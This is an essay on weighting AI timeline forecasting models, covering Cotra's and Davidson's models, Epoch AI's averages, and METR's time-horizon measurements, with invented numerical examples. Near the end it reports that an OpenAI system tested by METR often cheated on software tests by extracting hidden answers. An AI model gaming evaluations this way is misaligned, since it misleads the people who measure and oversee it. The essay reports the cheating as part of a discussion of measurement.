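Rescaling removes any probability that none of the models is accurate. Suppose that at most one model can be accurate, and that one person gives Cotra's model a 10% chance of being essentially accurate, Davidson's 5%, and the others none. Someone else gives the same two models 60% and 30%. After rescaling, both people have weights of 67% and 33%, although the first thinks there is an 85% chance that no model on the list is accurate. The rescaled weights are closest to the conditional reading, the probability that a model is accurate if one of them is.

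Epoch AI nevertheless uses the weights as proxies for credences when it averages the models. Its formula multiplies the probability that each model's assumptions hold by the chance of advanced AI under those assumptions, and adds up the results. This is valid only if exactly one model's assumptions hold, and the five models don't fit this condition well. Davidson's central forecast puts a quarter of its initial weight on rules built from Cotra's anchors. The brain simulation model is about a different technology, and the review suggests reading it as a rough limit on how late advanced AI could arrive if other approaches fail.

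### Weighting forecasters instead of models

The review separately weights forecasts that people made by judgment. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, got the highest average weight, 40%. The forecasting site Metaculus got 23%, Cotra's personal forecast got 17%, a forecast by Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, got 12%, and a survey of AI researchers got 8%.

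These weights represent how likely each forecaster is to be well calibrated on this question, meaning that the forecaster's probabilities are about as high as they should be. Several forecasters can be well calibrated at once, so a weight can't be the probability that one forecaster alone is right. Epoch AI therefore combines these forecasts differently, by converting each probability to odds, raising the odds to the power of the forecaster's weight, and multiplying the results. The five forecasts for 2050 range from 40% to 63% and combine to 57%.

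The staff had some evidence for these weights, because Samotsvety and Metaculus had answered many earlier questions. But the staff used that evidence informally, and Epoch AI notes that Metaculus's accuracy on long-term questions about AI is unclear.

### Revisions without a rule

Most revisions to these forecasts have also come from judgment. In 2022, two years after her report, Cotra moved her median earlier, to 2040. According to Epoch AI, two of her reasons were that she now required less of an AI system before calling it transformative and that she thought scaling up existing methods was more likely to be enough. She still used the same general model, but no formula determined how far these considerations should move the date.

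Samotsvety also moved its forecasts to earlier dates. A large part of the change seems to have come from giving less weight to models like Davidson's, which extrapolate from how often comparable things have happened, and more weight to models of how AI itself is progressing. The forecasters changed these weights after seeing new AI systems and finding the second kind of model more convincing than before.

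*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, credits Cotra's report with anticipating the AI boom but says that a forecast centered on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". It says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect today's methods to reach a dead end. Its assessment of the 2050s forecast is a judgment about the state of the debate, since no outcome has yet shown the forecast to be wrong.

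If the date was too late, changing the anchors' weights wouldn't necessarily have been the right correction. The weights only cover how much computation is needed, while every anchor relies on similar projections of prices, efficiency and spending. If spending grows faster than projected, all the dates are too late. Moving weight to the lifetime anchor would make the average date earlier, but it would also imply that transformative AI needs less computation, and faster spending isn't evidence of that.

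Davidson's rule moves the forecast in the opposite direction from these revisions. Until AGI arrives, every update of the weights favors the rules that gave it the lowest chance of arriving by then. Davidson calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. This calculation uses his original projections of research and spending, which a forecaster would have to replace now. Faster growth in either could raise the estimate, because more trials would take place before 2036. But his framework doesn't count the achievements of AI systems as evidence. He designed it as a starting point for people to adjust.

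## What goes wrong if timeline weights are treated as credences in a true model?

The absence of AGI is weak evidence, so it hardly moved Davidson's weights. Measurements of AI progress can move the weights of rival models much further. The best-known series comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, and tracks the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

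METR originally found that the horizon of the best systems doubled about every 7 months. Some later accounts of the series, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), give 4 months. A forecaster could treat these rates as rival models and use BMA to weigh them.

### Two doubling times, both wrong

In this invented example, the horizon doubles every 7 months in one model and every 4 months in the other, and the forecaster gives each model a weight of one half. The true doubling time is 5 months. The forecaster knows the starting horizon and gets one reading a year. Each reading happens to lie exactly on the true path, but the forecaster doesn't know that and assumes the readings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

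| Month | Doublings so far | 4-month model's prediction | 7-month model's prediction | Odds on the 4-month model | Average wait for ten more doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 55.0 months |
| 12 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 1 | 53.4 months |
| 24 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 to 1 | 47.5 months |
| 36 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 22 to 1 | 41.3 months |
| 48 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 6.9 | 740 to 1 | 40.0 months |

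With this error, a model that misses a reading by m doublings loses 2m² nats of log-likelihood. After three readings, the 4-month model has lost 10.1 nats and the 7-month model 13.2. The difference of 3.1 nats gives odds of about 22 to 1, or a weight of 96% on the 4-month model. The 4-month model does better because its growth rate, 0.25 doublings a month, is slightly closer to the true 0.20 than the 7-month model's 0.14.

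After three years, the forecaster expects ten more doublings to take about 41 months, but they will take 50. The third reading is 3.6 standard errors below the 4-month model's prediction and 4.1 above the 7-month model's. A simple check of each model against the data would have rejected both, but BMA only compares the models with each other.

Keeping the weights equal wouldn't describe the true path either. The average wait for ten doublings would be 55 months, but all the probability would still be on 40 months and 70 months. Putting 2/3 of the weight on 40 months and 1/3 on 70 would give the right average, 50 months, but still put no probability near it.

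Allowing a continuous range of doubling times solves the problem. If every growth rate between those of the two models is equally plausible at the start, the three readings imply a 95% probability that the doubling time is between 4.5 and 5.6 months. Ten more doublings should then take between 45 and 56 months.

### Readings that share their errors

The odds of 22 to 1 hold only if the errors in the three readings are independent. The errors in METR's readings aren't, because METR tests successive AI systems on largely the same tasks. If the set of tasks makes growth look too fast, it does so in every comparison between old and new systems.

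METR (2026) released a new version of the series, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and more than two thirds of the new set came from the old one. The doubling time depends on both the tasks and the starting year:

| AI systems included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for systems before 2023) |
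| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A measured doubling time of about 155 days would support a 4-month model and a 7-month model equally. For systems since 2023, the old tasks give a longer doubling time, which favors the 7-month model, and the new tasks give a shorter one, which favors the 4-month model. However, METR's 95% intervals, 129 to 211 days for the old tasks and 107 to 161 days for the new ones, both include 155. The two sets of AI systems differ slightly, but METR thinks the new tasks also probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

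Some of the uncertainty mainly affects recent systems. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, the best systems all look better than they are. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the original set had only 14 tasks.

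In March, METR (2026) reported a correction in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A mistake in the statistical fit had tended to lower the estimated time horizons of weak AI systems and raise those of strong ones, which made growth look faster. Fixing it reduced the estimates for recent systems by up to 20%.

A 20% correction to one reading, though small next to a doubling, can change the model weights a lot. Suppose the third reading in the invented example had originally been too high and needed a 20% reduction. The odds on the 4-month model would have been about 3,100 to 1 before the correction and 22 to 1 after it, a drop by a factor of about 140.

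A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. METR calculates its 50% and 80% time horizons from the same fitted curves. If each series favored the 4-month model by 22 to 1, a forecaster who treated them as independent would get combined odds of about 480 to 1.

Repeated runs of one AI system on the same task also give overlapping evidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third and fails every time on another third. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that all runs had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than six separate tasks.

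Allowing for shared errors lowers the odds considerably. Suppose the choice of tasks shifts all the readings alike, making the measured growth rate too high or too low with a standard deviation of 15% of the true rate. That is a reasonable size, since METR's change of tasks raised the measured rate for the period since 2023 by about 26%. In the example, the odds after three readings would then be only 1.5 to 1, and more readings on the true path from the same tasks would never push them above 1.6 to 1. The forecaster would need a different set of tasks to learn much more.

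*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) points out that METR's original analysis first estimates each system's horizon and then fits a trend line to those estimates as if they were exact. A forecaster who takes the line's good fit as evidence can therefore easily overlook the errors in the estimates.

### The last step to AGI

To get a date for AGI from a trend in time horizons, a forecaster also has to assume how long a horizon AGI requires. Suppose the 4-month model assumes one working month, and the 7-month model assumes ten working years. If the forecaster weights each model as a whole, the three readings raise the probability of the one-month requirement from 50% to 96%. But the readings are evidence only about the growth rate, since both requirements are compatible with every reading so far.

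The forecaster can avoid this by weighting the growth rates and the requirements separately, so that the readings change only the weights on the growth rates. The requirement would remain a matter of judgment. That judgment is important because, even with the correct 5-month doubling time, the predicted AGI dates under the two requirements are almost three years apart.

The shape of the trend is also hard to learn from past data. Suppose each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, starting at 5.8 months. The first seven doublings then take 35 months, the same as with a steady doubling time of 5 months. Even if the three yearly readings lie exactly on the steady path, they favor it by only 1.4 to 1. After that, ten more doublings take 50 months on the steady path and 32 on the accelerating one, while twenty more take 100 months on the steady path and 51 on the accelerating one.

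Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original paper, discusses this problem in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). He thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, which would mean that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one parameter controls how quickly this happens. Kwa says there is little data on this parameter, yet changing it can move the predicted date of the first AI system that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

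For systems released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fit much better than one that becomes infinite at a finite date. *Think Fast* (2026) found a smaller difference on another collection of benchmarks, which AI systems answered without writing out their reasoning. The exponential curve explained 87% of the variation and the other curve 82%. Resampling the data also greatly changed the date at which the second curve becomes infinite. These fits are reasonable evidence for exponential growth so far, but they don't test whether growth changes near AGI.

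The kind of task may matter as well as its length. Kwa notes that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, AI systems had to design new evaluations in one of them, and METR's staff didn't find any of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who thinks AGI depends on judgment should learn more from tasks like these than from another data point on the coding trend.

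### Only one arrival

AGI can arrive only once, so nobody can learn the weights of arrival models from a series of arrivals, the way a weather forecaster can compare two models on hundreds of days. If AGI arrived in a year to which a fast model had given a 20% chance and a slow model 10%, the odds on the fast model would double. But that would be the only such result, and it would come too late to improve the forecast.

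Learning a useful blend takes even more data, as the coin examples showed, so nobody can set weights on arrival dates by stacking. A forecaster who describes the weights as shares in a blend still has to choose them by judgment.

Other technologies could provide more outcomes, but the forecaster would have to judge which ones are similar enough to AGI. METR's repeated readings are also useful for comparing growth rates. They are evidence about when AGI will arrive only if the forecaster assumes a particular connection between the horizon and AGI, and that assumption has no record of successes and failures.

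### When all the models fail together

The 7-month and 4-month models have different growth rates but share several assumptions. Both use a constant doubling time and the same kind of task, and both treat every doubling as an equal step toward AGI. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the error affects both models, so combining them won't correct it.

Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps. They estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and found little increase between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the nearly linear relationship over most of the current range will continue for longer tasks. Lewis (2026) objects more generally in *General capability*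 that no scale exists on which each extra unit of AI capability is the same amount of improvement.

Recent evidence also challenges the constant doubling time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by TheZvi, quotes a METR report on the AI company Anthropic. The report estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If progress did speed up this much, any model with a constant doubling time is too slow for the recent period or too fast for the earlier one.

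In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that such models are far too optimistic about real work. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's series give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months under the 4-month model and 35 months under the 7-month model.

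Part of this gap may come from how people measure task length. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself, and he notes that specialists can be up to ten times as fast as the programmers whose times METR uses. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of about three unexplained. His comparison is better evidence against applying METR's horizons directly to office work than it is about when AGI will arrive.

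These two pieces of evidence point in opposite directions, so a forecaster should reserve some probability for dates both earlier and later than the models imply. Cotra's remainder covered only the possibility that her anchors were too low. In the invented example, BMA gives about a 4% chance that ten more doublings will take longer than 40 months. If the forecaster reserves 20% and puts half of it on longer waits, the chance rises to about 13%. The true wait is 50 months, so 13% is still too low, but the forecast no longer almost rules out a wait that long.

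Like any catch-all, the held-back share has no definite likelihood, so BMA can't update it. Adding models that share assumptions doesn't remove the need for it. For example, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a METR researcher's timelines model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. Giving each a full share of the weight would count much of the same reasoning twice.

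### The case for using credences

Despite these problems, treating the weights as rough credences has advantages. Readers can see how much each model contributes to the forecast and replace the weights with their own. The forecaster also has to say how new evidence should change the weights. Without such a rule, the forecaster can easily move weight toward whichever model has recently become more popular.

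The practical harm is small while the evidence is weak. In the invented example, the average wait was 53.4 months after one reading and 47.5 months after two, both much closer to the true 50 than either model's forecast. The three readings did harm because the forecaster assumed they were fairly precise. If the forecaster had assumed a standard error of one doubling instead of half a doubling, the odds after three readings would have been only 2.2 to 1, and the average wait 49.5 months.

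METR's intervals have in the past implied an error of about half a doubling. Kwa says they have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction but are wider for the latest systems. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which implies a standard error of about one doubling. Weights that reflect this uncertainty would change slowly.

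The example favors averaging, though, because the truth lies between the models, so a blend can match it. The weights can also become extreme quickly. In the table, one more reading changed the odds from 3:1 to 22:1, and the forecaster could not tell from the formula that both models had failed.

Rough credences are therefore reasonable for arrival models whose only data are years without AGI, provided that the forecaster reserves some probability for models not on the list. They are much harder to defend when a formula has put 96% on one of two trend models and the forecaster believes neither. The exact figure then mostly reflects assumptions about the errors and the choice of models to compare.

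### What a forecaster can do

It helps to attach each weight to a statement that will turn out true or false. A forecaster could estimate the probability that the growth rate over the next three years will be closer to that of a 4-month doubling time than a 7-month one, instead of giving the 4-month model a credence. In the invented example, the continuous range gives that statement a probability of 63% if the trend continues, compared with BMA's weight of 96%. For arrival models, the forecaster can at least say whether a weight is the probability that the model is true or a judgment of how useful it is.

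The forecaster should also write down the update rule before the data arrive, including which readings count, how large their errors are and how much of the error they share. A learning rate of one half is a simple precaution that reduces the odds from 22:1 to 4.7:1, but an explicit estimate of the shared error is better if one is available.

The held-back share needs a size, a range of dates and a condition for changing it. For instance, the forecaster could start with 20% and double it whenever a reading is more than three standard errors from every model's prediction. The third reading in the example would have triggered this rule. The numbers are a matter of judgment, but choosing them in advance makes it harder to ignore a result that none of the models predicted.

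Finally, the models should make predictions that can be scored before AGI arrives. The 4-month model predicts that a 16-hour horizon will grow to 128 hours in a year, while the 7-month model predicts about 52. The log score can compare their full forecasts, including their uncertainty. If both score badly, the forecaster should replace them or reserve more probability for the possibility that both are wrong, even if one scored much better than the other.

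These horizons have become harder to measure. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Those estimates differ by more than four doublings, while the two models' predictions for a year ahead differ by only 1.3 doublings. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

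Forecasters should therefore agree beforehand on the tasks and how to treat cheating, and score some predictions that don't depend on METR's horizons. These predictions could include how often AI systems complete real research tasks of a given length inside a company, or when METR's staff will first find an AI-designed evaluation useful. They would also test assumptions about judgment and open-ended work, which the trend in coding tasks mostly doesn't test.
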